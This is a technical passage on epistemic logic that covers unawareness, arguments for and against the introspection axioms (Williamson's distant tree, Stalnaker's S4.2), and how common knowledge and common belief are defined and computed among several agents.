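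Suppose she is unaware of E at some state. Then she is also unaware of the event U(E), by the last condition. The first condition, applied to U(E), implies that she does not know that she does not know U(E). But she never knows U(E), so the event that she does not know U(E) is all of Ω. Hence she does not know Ω, which contradicts necessity, the property that every agent with a possibility correspondence always knows Ω. Therefore she is never unaware of anything.

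The proof does not use negative introspection, so giving it up cannot avoid the result. Dekel and colleagues add that if one drops necessity but keeps monotonicity, an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Unawareness is therefore a good objection to defining knowledge as the inclusion of P(ω) in E, but not to axiom 5 in particular. Someone who wanted to keep possibility correspondences could reject the third condition, since Watson satisfies the other two, but would then have to accept an agent who, like Watson, is aware of exactly what she is unaware of.

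Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini had reached a similar conclusion by defining awareness in terms of knowledge. An agent is aware of E if she knows E or knows that she does not know it, so axiom 5 amounts to awareness of everything. They also require symmetry, meaning that an agent who is aware of E is aware of ¬E. In *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* (1999), they recall their earlier result that adding symmetry to S4 gives S5.

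The example of the light shows why. At b the agent is unaware of {a}, since she neither knows it nor knows that she doesn't. But she is aware of the complement {b}, because she doesn't know {b} at any state and so always knows that she doesn't. The same asymmetry arises in every S4 correspondence that violates axiom 5. Any such correspondence has two states x and y with y ∈ P(x) but x ∉ P(y). Let E be the event that the agent has ruled out x.

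1. At x she has not ruled out x, so E is false there and she does not know it.
2. At y she has ruled out x, and by positive introspection she knows that she has. She therefore knows E at y, and since she considers y possible at x, she does not know at x that she does not know E. So at x she is unaware of E.
3. There is no state at which she knows ¬E. Wherever she has ruled out x, ¬E is false. Wherever she considers x possible, she also considers y possible, by transitivity, and ¬E is false at y.
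4. She therefore always knows that she does not know ¬E, so at x she is aware of ¬E but not of E.

Dekel and colleagues think that two levels of ignorance are not enough for unawareness. Their objection, which they illustrate with Watson, also applies to the light example. At b the agent knows that she does not know that she does not know {a}, so it is hard to call her unaware of {a}.

The proposed repairs all change the framework. Modica and Rustichini restrict the rules of inference, so that an agent who has never thought of q cannot pass from knowing p to knowing "p or q". Within her awareness she reasons like an S5 agent, but her partition is of a smaller space that leaves out whatever she has not thought of. Dekel and colleagues sketch a model with subjective states, at which some propositions are neither true nor false. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* avoids their theorem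 by slightly weakening one of its key axioms. None of these authors recommends going back to S4 correspondences on the original Ω.

### The distant tree

Aucher, following Hintikka, lists Plato, Aristotle, Augustine, Spinoza and Schopenhauer as supporters of positive introspection. The argument from the missing signal also supports it, since every partition satisfies axiom 4. It suits knowledge that comes from proofs too, because someone who has a proof can check that she has one. Geanakoplos mentions a suggestion by Hyun Song Shin that truth and positive introspection are the only properties such knowledge need have. According to Aucher, internalist epistemologists tend to accept the axiom and externalists tend to reject it. Roughly, internalists think a believer must be able to inspect for herself whatever turns her belief into knowledge, while externalists allow it to depend on other facts,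 such as how reliable her eyesight is.

The best-known argument against positive introspection comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Someone judges the height of a distant tree by eye. Her eyesight cannot separate neighbouring heights, so she knows something about the height only if it would still be true were the tree slightly taller or shorter. If we measure the height n in whole units and allow a margin of one unit, her possibility set is

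P(n) = {n − 1, n, n + 1},

without the −1 when n is 0. Suppose the tree is 20 units tall. She can see that it is there, so she knows that its height is not 0. Suppose also that she understands the limits of her eyesight.

1. By positive introspection, she knows that she knows the height is not 0.
2. She knows that if the height were 1, she would not know that it is not 0, because 0 would be within her margin of error.
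3. She can infer that the height is not 1, so she knows this too.
4. By the same reasoning she knows that the height is not 2, not 3, and eventually not 20.

But the height is 20, and nobody can know something false. The argument assumes truth, positive introspection, that the agent knows what follows from her knowledge, and that she knows her margin of error. Williamson blames positive introspection. The correspondence P(n) shows that the other assumptions are consistent, since they all hold in it and only positive introspection fails. The agent at 20 knows that the height is not 0, she knows the limits of her eyesight because they are the same at every state, and she never knows anything false.

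Let E be the event that the tree is at least 10 units tall. She knows E when the height is at least 11 and knows that she knows it when the height is at least 12. Each further level of knowledge requires one more unit of height, so at a height of 15 she has five levels of knowledge of E but not six. In general, she has m levels of knowledge of an event at n exactly when the event holds at every height within m units of n. If an event is false at some height k, she does not know it at k, and at any other height n she has fewer than |n − k| levels of knowledge of it. So the only event she knows at every level is Ω, which contains no information about the tree.

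If an S4 or S5 agent knows something, she also knows that she knows it, and so on at every level. The observer of the tree would have the same property if we enlarged her possibility sets until they were transitive, but she would then know nothing about the tree's height. For each height she considered possible, she would also have to consider the neighbouring heights possible, then their neighbours, and so on until every height was included.

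According to Aucher, the philosophers Denis Bonnay and Paul Égré reply with a "centered semantics" that keeps positive introspection without making P transitive. Ordinarily, whether she knows at 15 that she knows E depends on what she would know at 14 and at 16. In centered semantics, every nested "she knows" refers back to her possibility set at the actual height, which is {14, 15, 16}. If E holds throughout that set, she knows E, knows that she knows it, and so on at every further level. The drawback is that her knowledge of her own knowledge no longer has a margin of error, and the dispute is over whether it should have one.

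A more conventional reply enlarges the state space, as Dekel and Gul did for the ozone layer. Each state records both the height h and the observer's visual impression r, which is never more than one unit off. Suppose she can tell exactly what her impression is. If it is r, she considers three states possible, those with that impression and a height of r − 1, r or r + 1. These sets form a partition, so both introspection axioms hold. When her impression is 11 or more, she knows that the tree is at least 10 units tall, knows that she knows it, and so on at every level. Williamson's defenders can answer that she cannot tell r exactly, because an impression of 16 is about as hard to tell from an impression of 17 as the heights themselves are, and that the margin of error therefore comes back. Enlarging the state space seems more convincing when the observer reads a digital instrument than when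 she judges by eye.

The tree violates both introspection axioms, but one can also fail without the other. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) presents a logic in which 4 is valid and 5 is not. It describes players who may or may not know one another's strategies. A state records the strategies, the history of play, and who knows whose strategy. In one example, player a can move to make p true or q true, and a's strategy is to make p true. Player b does not know this strategy, so she does not know that p will be true after the move. But she considers possible a state in which she knows the strategy and therefore knows that p will be true. So b does not know that she does not know that p will be true.

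This happens because Sierra Miranda and Studer let a player consider it possible that she has more information than she actually has, but not that she has less. They therefore assume positive introspection. Player b, like the agent who learns nothing from the dark, cannot tell that nobody has informed her of a's strategy. If she could, she would rule out the state at which somebody had. Sierra Miranda and Studer show that negative introspection returns when all strategies are common knowledge, since there is then nothing more to learn about them. Truth also holds only conditionally in their logic. If the history of play contradicts the strategies a player has information about, she considers no state possible and so "knows" every sentence, including false ones.

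### When one agent both knows and believes

Aucher objects to negative introspection with a case that involves neither inattention nor unawareness. A professor is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday, but it is on Tuesday. Since the seminar isn't on Thursday, she doesn't know that it is. By negative introspection, she would have to know that she doesn't know it, yet she is sure that she does.

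The story contains the materials for a more general argument, which uses four premises about knowledge and belief.

- Negative introspection for knowledge: ¬KE ⊆ K¬KE.
- Knowledge implies belief: KE ⊆ BE.
- Belief is consistent: BE ⊆ ¬B¬E.
- Believing something implies believing that one knows it: BE ⊆ BKE.

Suppose that an agent believes E but does not know it.

1. By negative introspection, she knows that she does not know E.
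2. Since knowledge implies belief, she believes that she does not know E.
3. Since she believes E, she also believes that she knows E.
4. Her beliefs are therefore inconsistent, which the third premise excludes.

So she knows whatever she believes. If knowledge is also true, she has no false beliefs. This is the collapse described earlier using possibility sets, and its derivation does not assume that knowledge is true. Halpern (1996), in *Should knowledge entail belief*, treats Lenzen's argument as an attack on S5 as a logic of knowledge. The argument counts against S5 only if the other three premises are secure, and each of the last two ways out in the table below gives up one of them instead.

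The table shows the flat-earther under each solution. The middle row needs a third state, c, where the earth is flat, as it is at b.

| Premise given up | Her knowledge sets | Her belief set | Does she believe at a that she knows the earth is flat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative introspection | K(a) = {a, b}, K(b) = {b} | {b} | yes |
| Knowledge implies belief, for sentences about her own knowledge | K(a) = K(b) = {a, b}, K(c) = {c} | {c} | yes |
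| Believing implies believing that one knows | K(a) = K(b) = {a, b} | {b} | no |

Robert Stalnaker gives up negative introspection for knowledge. In the system of his *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006), knowledge satisfies S4, the last three premises of the collapse hold, and the agent knows what she does and does not believe. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, a study of this system, explains that the agent has direct access to her beliefs, which are states of mind, but not to the truth that knowledge also requires. The flat-earther's situation at a seems to her just like her situation at b, where the earth is flat and she knows it. This answers the argument from the missing signal, because she cannot tell at a which states her knowledge leaves open.

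In Stalnaker's system one can define belief in terms of knowledge:

BE = ¬K¬KE.

The agent believes E exactly when she does not know that she does not know E. First suppose she believes E. Then she believes that she knows E, so by consistency she does not believe that she does not know E. Since knowledge implies belief, she does not know that she does not know E. Conversely, suppose she does not believe E. Then she knows that she does not believe E. She also knows that knowledge implies belief, so she knows that she does not know E.

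Substituting this definition into the consistency axiom gives a new axiom for knowledge, ¬K¬KE ⊆ K¬K¬E. Adding it to S4 gives S4.2, a logic between S4 and S5. The correspondence must meet the conditions for S4, and P(b) and P(c) must also overlap whenever b and c both belong to P(a). *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* shows that S4.2 and the definition of belief together imply all of Stalnaker's axioms, and that the logic of belief on its own is exactly KD45. Knowledge still requires more than true belief. Let P(x) = {x, y, z}, P(y) = {y, z} and P(z) = {z}, and let p be true at x and z only. At x, p is true and the agent believes it, because she considers z possible and would know p there. But she does not know p, because she also considers y possible, where p is false.

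The flat-earther's knowledge sets in the first row of the table are those of the light example with a and b exchanged. At the state where she considers both possibilities open, Geanakoplos would take her to be in doubt, but on Stalnaker's definition she is convinced, and wrong. The agent who remembers only good reports likewise believes at every state that both reports are good, because she always considers it possible that they are, and she would know it if they were. The definition would give Watson contradictory beliefs at c, where he would believe both that the state is a and that it is b. The overlap condition excludes his correspondence for this reason. A modeller who adopts an S4 correspondence must therefore still decide what the agent believes about things she doesn't know.

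Stalnaker accepts positive introspection for knowledge only provisionally. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* shows that the logic of belief remains KD45 if one drops this axiom and keeps his others. If one keeps only the definition of belief and the overlap condition, an agent can believe two things without believing both together. The distant tree is an example. When the tree is 15 units tall, the observer considers a height of 14 possible, and at that height she would know that the tree is between 13 and 15. She also considers 16 possible, where she would know that it is between 15 and 17. By the definition, she believes both. Together they imply that the tree is exactly 15 units tall, but she would not know that at any height, so she does not believe it.

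Stalnaker's most controversial axiom is that anyone who believes something also believes that they know it. People often believe that it will rain tomorrow without thinking that they know it. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* accepts Lenzen's view that there are several concepts of belief, each with its own logic, and takes Stalnaker's to be close to conviction. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) argues instead that Stalnaker's principles seem plausible only because we conflate what the agent knows from the evidence she has with what she could come to know from evidence that is out there. It therefore adds a separate operator for what is knowable and defines belief in terms of both knowledge and knowability.

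Halpern keeps negative introspection and attributes the collapse to the premise that knowledge implies belief. The usual arguments for this premise concern sentences about the world, such as "it is raining", but the collapse argument applies it to "she does not know E", a sentence about the agent's own knowledge. Halpern shows that the collapse argument fails if the premise covers only sentences that do not mention knowledge or belief.

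The three-state flat-earther in the table is an agent of this kind. At a, she knows that she does not know the earth to be flat, yet she believes that the state is c, where she would know it to be flat. She believes whatever she knows about the shape of the earth, because the earth has the same shape in b and c. But her information at a rules out c, the only state she believes possible, so she knows the event {a, b} and believes its complement. This solution therefore requires a language that separates sentences about the world from sentences about knowledge. It is not available to someone who works only with events and requires KE ⊆ BE for all of them.

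Others deny that believing something implies believing that one knows it. One example is Battigalli and Bonanno's framework, which combines an information partition with a KD45 correspondence inside it. This denial seems wrong for the professor with the wrong day in her diary, since she does think that she knows. It fits better when "knowing" means that the agent's observations exclude every alternative, which is how economists use information partitions. A trader may give probability 1 to a rise in a share price and still admit that nothing she has observed excludes a fall.

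## Common knowledge and common belief defined and computed

Several agents can each know something without knowing that the others know it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge, every student arrives for class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. If one of them says it out loud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end.

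### Levels of belief and chains of states

Let B_all E be the event that everybody believes E, which is the intersection of the events B_i E. At the second level, everybody believes that everybody believes E, and each further level adds another B_all. E is common belief at ω if every level holds there:

CB E = B_all E ∩ B_all B_all E ∩ B_all B_all B_all E ∩ …

If all the correspondences are partitions, the same formula defines common knowledge, written CK E.

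An equivalent condition on states avoids having to check infinitely many levels one by one. There is a step from a to b when at least one agent considers b possible at a. The reachable set P*(ω) contains every state reachable from ω in one or more steps, where each step can use any agent's correspondence. E is common belief at ω exactly when P*(ω) ⊆ E.

Everybody believes E at ω when E holds at every state one step away. The second level holds at ω when B_all E is true at every state one step away, so E is true at every state exactly two steps away. In general, level k holds at ω when E is true at every state exactly k steps away, so all the levels hold when E is true throughout P*(ω). This proof doesn't use any of the axioms D, T, 4 or 5.

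The state ω belongs to its own reachable set only if some chain of steps leads from ω back to itself. Such a chain always exists with partitions, because each state lies in its own possibility sets. With belief there may be none, and then a common belief can be false at ω.

An old puzzle shows that many levels of knowledge can hold without common knowledge. In the encyclopedia's version, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark are at a barbecue. Each may have sauce on their face, and each can see the other two faces but not their own. A state records who is messy, so there are eight states. Each step changes at most one face. Suppose all three are messy. Every state within two steps has at least one messy face, but three steps can reach the state where everyone is clean. The diners therefore have two levels of knowledge that somebody is messy, but not three. With a hundred messy diners, there would be ninety-nine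 levels but still no common knowledge.

The cook then announces that at least one of them is messy, which he would not have said if all were clean. The diners can now tell the all-clean state from the others, so no chain leads to it any more, and it is common knowledge that somebody is messy. All three already knew that somebody was messy, but the announcement lets them reason further. The cook rings a bell repeatedly, waiting for the messy diners to wipe their faces. Nobody moves at the first two rings, and all three reach for a napkin at the third.

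For S5 and KD45 agents, each level from the second on lies inside the one before it, because an agent who believes that she believes E also believes E. If there are finitely many states, the levels eventually stop shrinking, and the event that remains is CB E. We can therefore compute common belief either by computing successive levels until they stop shrinking or by growing the reachable set until no new state appears.

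### Fixed points and evident events

The third definition is circular, but harmlessly so. When a waiter who has spilled gravy on a guest says that it was his fault, the two of them are in a situation that includes their both knowing that they are in it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman based an account of common knowledge on this circularity, and Jon Barwise made it precise. In the present notation, CB E is the largest event X that satisfies

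X = B_all(E ∩ X).

Such an X is a fixed point: if we put it into the right-hand side, we get it back.

CB E satisfies the equation. By the conjunction property, everybody believes "E and CB E" exactly when everybody believes E and everybody believes each level. These conditions are exactly the levels of CB E, so their conjunction is CB E.

It is also the largest solution. If X is any solution, everybody believes both E and X wherever X holds, so X ⊆ B_all E and X ⊆ B_all X. By monotonicity, B_all X ⊆ B_all B_all E, so X lies inside the second level, and repeating the argument puts it inside every level. We need the word "largest" because the empty event is also a solution if the agents' beliefs are consistent. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) gets the same result for its own belief operators from two general theorems. Tarski's theorem guarantees a largest solution,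 and Kleene's shows that the levels converge to it.

The second half of the proof doesn't need X to be an exact solution. It is enough that wherever X holds, everybody believes X and everybody believes E. Call an event F evident if everybody believes F wherever F holds, that is, if F ⊆ B_all F. Lismont and Mongin (1994), in *On the Logic of Common Belief and Common Knowledge*, call such events "belief closed" and suggest an ambulance roaring down the street as an example. For knowledge, the usual term is self-evident. Evident events give a convenient test:

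- E is common belief at ω exactly when some evident event contains ω and everybody believes E throughout it.
- E is common knowledge at ω exactly when some self-evident event contains ω and lies inside E.

If E is common belief at ω, the event consisting of ω and its reachable set passes the first test. Conversely, any event that passes lies inside CB E, by the argument above. The test for knowledge can be simpler because everybody knows E throughout a self-evident event F exactly when F lies inside E. If everybody knows E throughout F, then E is true throughout F, so F lies inside E. Conversely, if F lies inside E, everybody knows F throughout F and therefore knows E. The first inference fails for belief because beliefs can be false, so the evident event in the test for belief may extend outside E.

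The shared circumstance, or basis, in David Lewis's account plays much the same role as an evident event. Everyone must have reason to believe that the basis holds, and the basis must give everyone reason to believe both E and that the others also have reason to believe the basis holds. According to the encyclopedia, Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden object that possible-worlds models lose part of this idea, because Lewis meant that one reason for belief provides another, which is more than one event being contained in another.

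The finite levels of belief and the fixed point can give different results if belief does not satisfy the conjunction property for infinitely many events. Suppose the states are 0, 1, 2, … and ∞. At each state n above 0, a single agent is sure that the state is n − 1, and at 0 she is sure that it is 0. At ∞ she believes an event if it contains all but finitely many of the numbered states. Let E be the event that the state is not 0. She believes E at 2 and above, believes that she believes it at 3 and above, and so on. Each level fails at only finitely many numbered states, so every level holds at ∞. But ∞ is the only state where they all hold, and she does not believe {∞} there, so she does not believe that all the levels hold. The only fixed point is the empty event.

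No possibility correspondence can represent her beliefs at ∞, so the difficulty does not affect models in which P_i defines belief. Lismont and Mongin study weaker logics in which belief need only be monotonic. They define common belief by evident events and show that continuing the levels beyond the finite ones until they stop shrinking gives the same result.

### Partitions and their common coarsening

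When every agent has a partition, every step is reversible, because two states in the same cell are each possible at the other. The reachable sets therefore partition Ω. Each is a union of cells of every agent's partition, so together they form a common coarsening of the agents' partitions. It is the finest one, because a cell of any common coarsening contains everything any agent considers possible at each of its states, and therefore everything reachable from them. Mathematicians call this finest common coarsening the meet of the partitions. Aumann defined E to be common knowledge at ω if E contains the cell of the meet containing ω, and used chains of overlapping cells to show that this agrees with the endless iteration.

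In an example with five states, agent 1 has the partition {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and agent 2 has the partition {1}, {2}, {3}, {4, 5}. From state 1 we can reach only 1 and 2. From state 3 we can reach 4 through agent 1's cell, and then 5 through agent 2's cell. The meet therefore has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, and the event {1, 2} is common knowledge at state 1.

Both agents know the event {3, 4} at state 3, but agent 1 considers state 4 possible, and at state 4 agent 2 cannot rule out state 5. So agent 1 does not know that agent 2 knows {3, 4}, and common knowledge fails at the second level.

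These calculations seem to assume that the agents know one another's partitions. Aumann replies that this loses no generality, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets information in that state. If agent 1 were unsure what agent 2 can observe, we would add states to represent the doubt and compute the meet in the larger model.

### One mistake at one state

Now suppose that agent 2 wrongly considers only state 3 possible at state 1, and that nothing else changes. Her correspondence still satisfies KD45. States 1 and 3 now form one cell, in which she is deluded at state 1.

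| State | Agent 1 | Agent 2 before | Reachable before | Agent 2 after | Reachable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | {1} | {1, 2} | {3} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| 2 | {1, 2} | {2} | {1, 2} | {2} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| 3 | {3, 4} | {3} | {3, 4, 5} | {3} | {3, 4, 5} |
| 4 | {3, 4} | {4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} | {4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} |
| 5 | {5} | {4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} | {4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} |

From state 1, agent 2's mistake leads to state 3, and the same steps as before lead from there to states 4 and 5. Every state is now reachable from state 1, so Ω is the only event that is common belief at state 1.

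Common belief in {1, 2} also fails at state 2, even though both agents believe {1, 2} there and neither is mistaken. Agent 1 cannot rule out state 1, where agent 2 would mistakenly believe that the state is 3. Agent 1 therefore does not believe that agent 2 believes {1, 2}, and this is enough to prevent common belief.

States 3, 4 and 5 keep their old reachable sets because no chain leads from them to 1. Since we can get from 1 to 3 but not back, the reachable sets no longer form a partition, and common belief loses negative introspection.

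### A common belief that is false

In this example, every state ω is in its own reachable set, so every common belief is true. This is not so in Bonanno's five-state model, introduced earlier, where both players are wrong at w3.

| State | One step away | Reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | w1 | {w1} |
| w2 | w1, w2 | {w1, w2} |
| w3 | w2, w4 | {w1, w2, w4, w5} |
| w4 | w4, w5 | {w4, w5} |
| w5 | w5 | {w5} |

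Starting from w3, the first step leads to w2 or w4, and the second can also lead to w1 or w5. No chain returns to w3. The event "the state is not w3" is therefore common belief at w3, where it is false. We can confirm this using Ω, which is always evident. Neither player considers w3 possible at any state, so both believe throughout Ω that the state is not w3. An evident event inside "not w3" would not work, because the event we use must contain w3.

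Battigalli and Bonanno observe that everything that is common belief at ω is true there exactly when ω ∈ P*(ω). For KD45 agents, this fails exactly where every agent is deluded. If at least one agent considers ω possible at ω, then ω is reachable from itself in one step. Conversely, suppose a chain from ω returns to ω, and let j be the agent whose correspondence gives the last step. Then j considers ω possible at some state, so by the Euclidean condition she also considers it possible at ω. At w2 and w4, only one of the two players is deluded, so everything that is common belief there is still true.

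### Finite axioms for an infinite definition

In the formal language of epistemic logic every sentence is finite, so no sentence can list all the levels. Logicians therefore add a separate operator for common belief and describe it by axioms. Bonanno gives three that suffice when added to the axioms for individual belief. Translated into events, they are:

1. CB E ⊆ B_i E for every agent i.
2. CB E ⊆ B_i CB E for every agent i.
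3. CB(¬E ∪ B_all E) ∩ B_all E ⊆ CB E.

The first two axioms imply that if E is common belief, then everybody believes E and everybody believes that E is common belief. All the levels follow from this. But these two axioms would also hold if only Ω were ever common belief, so we need the third to ensure that common belief is no stronger than the levels require.

The third axiom works like mathematical induction. Suppose everybody believes E at ω, and it is common belief that if E is true then everybody believes it. Then E is true at every state one step from ω. These states are reachable, so the implication holds at them and everybody believes E there. E is therefore also true two steps away, and so on for every later step.

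Lismont and Mongin compare three systems that combine the first two axioms with different versions of the induction principle. One version is a rule that if "E implies that everybody believes E" is a theorem, then so is "if everybody believes E, then E is common belief." All three systems have the same theorems, and each is sound and complete for Kripke models. They are also decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given sentence is a theorem. For common knowledge, we add the truth axiom for each agent, and then CK E ⊆ K_i E ⊆ E.

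These results bear on the common objection that common belief is impossible because it would require infinitely many steps of reasoning. Lismont and Mongin reply that agents who have common belief of E are in a position to derive the thousandth level, but need not have done so. This seems right, although it doesn't establish how often real people are in that position.

All these axioms relate common belief to individual belief. In *Common Belief Revisited*, Ågotnes (2025) gives a complete system for KD45 agents in a language whose only belief operator is common belief.

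### Common knowledge of events and of sentences

So far it has made little difference whether we speak of events or of the sentences that express them. For an individual's knowledge, the two agree in the canonical model of S5, whose states are maximal consistent sets of sentences, because two states lie in the same cell of an agent's partition exactly when she knows the same sentences at both. Simon (1999), in *The difference between common knowledge of formulas and sets*, shows that this fails for common knowledge. Simon uses a language without a common-knowledge operator and counts a sentence as common knowledge at a state when all its finite levels hold there. Two different cells of the meet can then have the same sentences as common knowledge, even though different events are common knowledge in them.

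A sentence contains only finitely many nested knowledge operators, and its truth at a state depends only on states within that many steps. But the chains that connect the states of a cell can be any length.

Simon assumes that the language has countably many sentences. If a set of sentences is exactly what is common knowledge in some cell, then this is true of either that cell alone or uncountably many cells. With two or more agents, there are uncountably many cells in which only the tautologies (the sentences that are true at every state) are common knowledge.

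To construct one such cell, Simon lists all the sentences that are not contradictory and, for each one, takes a finite model in which it is true at some state. He joins the models in a chain by merging a cell of one with a cell of the next, far enough from the chosen states that the listed sentences stay true at those states. Every state of the combined model is reachable from every other. If a sentence is not a tautology, its negation is on the list and is true somewhere in the model, so the sentence is not common knowledge. Simon shows that this cell cannot be the only one of its kind, so there are uncountably many.

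The gap arises only in infinite cells, because a finite cell is the only one with its set of commonly known sentences. The case of uncountably many sentences remains open, and Simon could not rule out even that exactly two cells might share a set.

The result also raises a practical problem in describing a game with infinitely many states. Ideally, the description would tell the players which cell they are in without revealing any of their private information. But a list of the commonly known sentences may fit uncountably many cells, and Simon knows of no straightforward way to specify one without describing a particular situation that could arise in it.

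## Which properties of individual belief carry over to the group

Common belief has its own possibility correspondence, P*, because E is common belief at ω exactly when the reachable set P*(ω) lies inside E. The equivalences between axioms and conditions therefore hold for CB as they do for an individual's operator. For example, CB satisfies the truth axiom when P* is reflexive and negative introspection when P* is Euclidean. A group therefore inherits an axiom from its members exactly when P* inherits the matching condition from the correspondences P_i.

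### Groups whose members have knowledge

Suppose every agent has an S4 correspondence. Each state ω lies in P_i(ω), so ω is reachable from itself in one step, and P* is reflexive. P* is also transitive, because if b is reachable from a and c from b, we can join the two chains into one from a to c. Common knowledge among S4 agents therefore satisfies S4.

The argument for transitivity does not depend on any property of the individual correspondences, so common belief has positive introspection even in a group whose members all lack it. As a result, the group can have very little common knowledge. In a group of two copies of the observer of the distant tree, the only common knowledge is the event Ω.

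If every agent has an S5 correspondence, the reachable sets are the cells of the meet of the agents' partitions, so P* is partitional and common knowledge satisfies S5.

Common knowledge among S4 agents can satisfy negative introspection even when no individual agent's knowledge does. Let agent 1 have P_1(a) = {a} and P_1(b) = {a, b}, and let agent 2 have the mirror image, P_2(a) = {a, b} and P_2(b) = {b}. Neither agent has a partition, but each state is reachable from the other through the two correspondences together. Ω is then the only event that can be common knowledge, and common knowledge satisfies S5. If both agents had P_1, P* would equal P_1 and negative introspection would fail. Common knowledge among S4 agents is therefore guaranteed to satisfy only S4.

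*Group Belief* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2020) compares common belief with two other ways of combining individual beliefs: the event that everybody believes E, written B_all E, and distributed belief, which is what the agents would believe if they pooled their information and kept only the states that all of them consider possible. The table lists which of the axioms T, D, 4 and 5 each group operator always satisfies, omitting D where T implies it.

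| Logic of each agent | Everybody believes | Common belief | Distributed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | T | T, 4, 5 | T, 4, 5 |
| S4 | T | T, 4 | T, 4 |
| KD45 | D | D, 4 | 4, 5 |

Theorists do not simply work with what everybody knows because, as the first column shows, even S5 agents can all know something without everybody knowing that everybody knows it. Among KD45 agents, distributed belief can be inconsistent. If one agent is sure that the state is b and another is sure that it is c, no state is compatible with their pooled beliefs. As Ågotnes and Wáng point out, the 1995 edition of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* gave distributed belief the consistency axiom, which made its system for KD45 agents unsound.

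### A misspelt name

Common belief among KD45 agents keeps D because P*(ω) contains each P_i(ω), which is never empty. It keeps 4 because joining two chains gives another chain. But it can lose 5, and *Intersubjective Consistency of Knowledge and Belief* (Bonanno and Nehring 1998) gives an example.

Agent 1 is a philosopher who knows how to spell his own name, Rabinowicz. Agent 2 mistakenly believes that the spelling is Rabinowizc and that this is common belief between them. Two states are enough to describe the situation, and the actual state is *a*.

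| State | Spelling | P_1 | P_2 | P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Rabinowicz | {a} | {b} | {a, b} |
| b | Rabinowizc | {b} | {b} | {b} |

Let E be the event {b}, that the spelling is Rabinowizc.

1. The reachable set lies inside E only at b, so CB E = {b}. At a, E is not common belief, since agent 1 knows that it is false.
2. The event that E is not common belief is therefore {a}.
3. Neither reachable set lies inside {a}, so CB ¬CB E = ∅. At a, it is not common belief that E is not common belief.

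The last step holds because agent 2 believes at a that E is common belief. The two correspondences are those of the informed and the convinced agent in the flat-earth example, and both satisfy KD45. In *Common Belief with the Logic of Individual Belief*, Bonanno and Nehring (1999) use the same model to prove that negative introspection for common belief does not follow from the axioms for KD45 agents together with those for common belief.

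No common belief in this example is false, because every state is reachable from itself. P* has the same form as the S4 correspondence of the agent who learns nothing when the light is off.

The usual defence of negative introspection is that an agent has access to her own state of mind. This defence does not extend to a group, because whether E is common belief depends on several minds, and each agent has direct access only to her own. Agent 2 knows what she herself believes about the spelling, but she is wrong about what agent 1 believes, and so about what they believe in common.

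The same example can also separate common belief from common knowledge if each agent has an information partition as well as a belief correspondence, as in Battigalli and Bonanno's framework. Agent 1 knows which state he is in. Agent 2's information does not distinguish a from b, so her only knowledge set is {a, b}, although at both states she believes that the state is b.

At state b, the spelling really is Rabinowizc, both agents believe this, and E is common belief. But agent 2 cannot rule out a, the only other state, where E is not common belief. She correctly believes that E is common belief but does not know it, so this cannot be common knowledge at b. CK CB E therefore holds at neither state and is empty. Individuals in this framework always know what they believe, but a group may not commonly know what it commonly believes. Bonanno and Nehring consider this more striking than the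 failure of negative introspection.

Agent 2's mistake about the spelling is not enough to cause either failure. In a second version of the story, she still believes that the spelling is Rabinowizc, but she is no longer sure that agent 1 agrees. This version has three states, with the spelling Rabinowicz at a and Rabinowizc at b and c. Agent 1 is sure of a at a and b, and sure of c at c. Agent 2 considers b and c possible at every state. All three states are reachable from each state, so Ω is the only common belief and negative introspection holds. Agent 2 is still wrong about the spelling at a, but she has no false beliefs about which events are common belief. The general conditions that restore axiom 5 also concern the agents' beliefs about common belief.

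### What remains of axiom 5

D and 4 do not exhaust the properties of common belief among KD45 agents. For every event E,

CB(¬CB E ∪ E) = Ω.

It is always common belief that if E is common belief, then E is true. Ågotnes writes this axiom as C(Cφ → φ) and traces the observation to Bonanno.

To prove it, let b be any state reachable from a, and let j be the agent who takes the last step to b. As in the single-agent case, j considers b possible at b. So b is reachable from itself, and every event that is common belief at b is true at b. Since this holds at every state reachable from a, it is common belief at a that all common beliefs are true.

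The state a itself may be an exception, since it need not be reachable from any state. At w3 in Bonanno's five-state model, the players have a false common belief, and they also commonly believe that they have no false common beliefs.

The new axiom follows from 5 but not from D and 4. Suppose the states are 0, 1, 2, … and P(n) contains all numbers greater than n. This correspondence is serial and transitive, but no state is possible from itself. At 1 the agent believes the number is at least 2, and she is wrong. Since she considers 1 possible at 0, she does not believe at 0 that all her beliefs are true. No group of KD45 agents could have this correspondence as its P*.

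Another property depends on the number of agents. If there are two agents and y₁, y₂ and y₃ are any three states reachable from a, then some state z reachable from a reaches at least two of them. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle.

1. Choose a chain from a to each of the three states. Each chain begins with a step by one of the two agents, so at least two chains begin with a step by the same agent. Call this agent j, and suppose these are the chains to y₁ and y₂.
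2. Let z be the first state after a on the chain to y₁, and z′ the first state after a on the chain to y₂. Agent j considers both possible at a. Since P_j is Euclidean, she also considers both possible at z.
3. From z we can therefore continue along the first chain to y₁, or step to z′ and continue along the second chain to y₂. If either chain has only one step, its end is z or z′ itself, which is one step from z.

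With n agents, the same argument works for any n + 1 reachable states.

In a group of two, if it is common belief that at least two of the events E₁, E₂ and E₃ are common belief, then at least one of them is. Suppose none of them is common belief at a. Then each event is false at some state reachable from a. Some state z reachable from a reaches two of these states, so at z at most one of the three events is common belief. So it is not common belief at a that at least two of them are.

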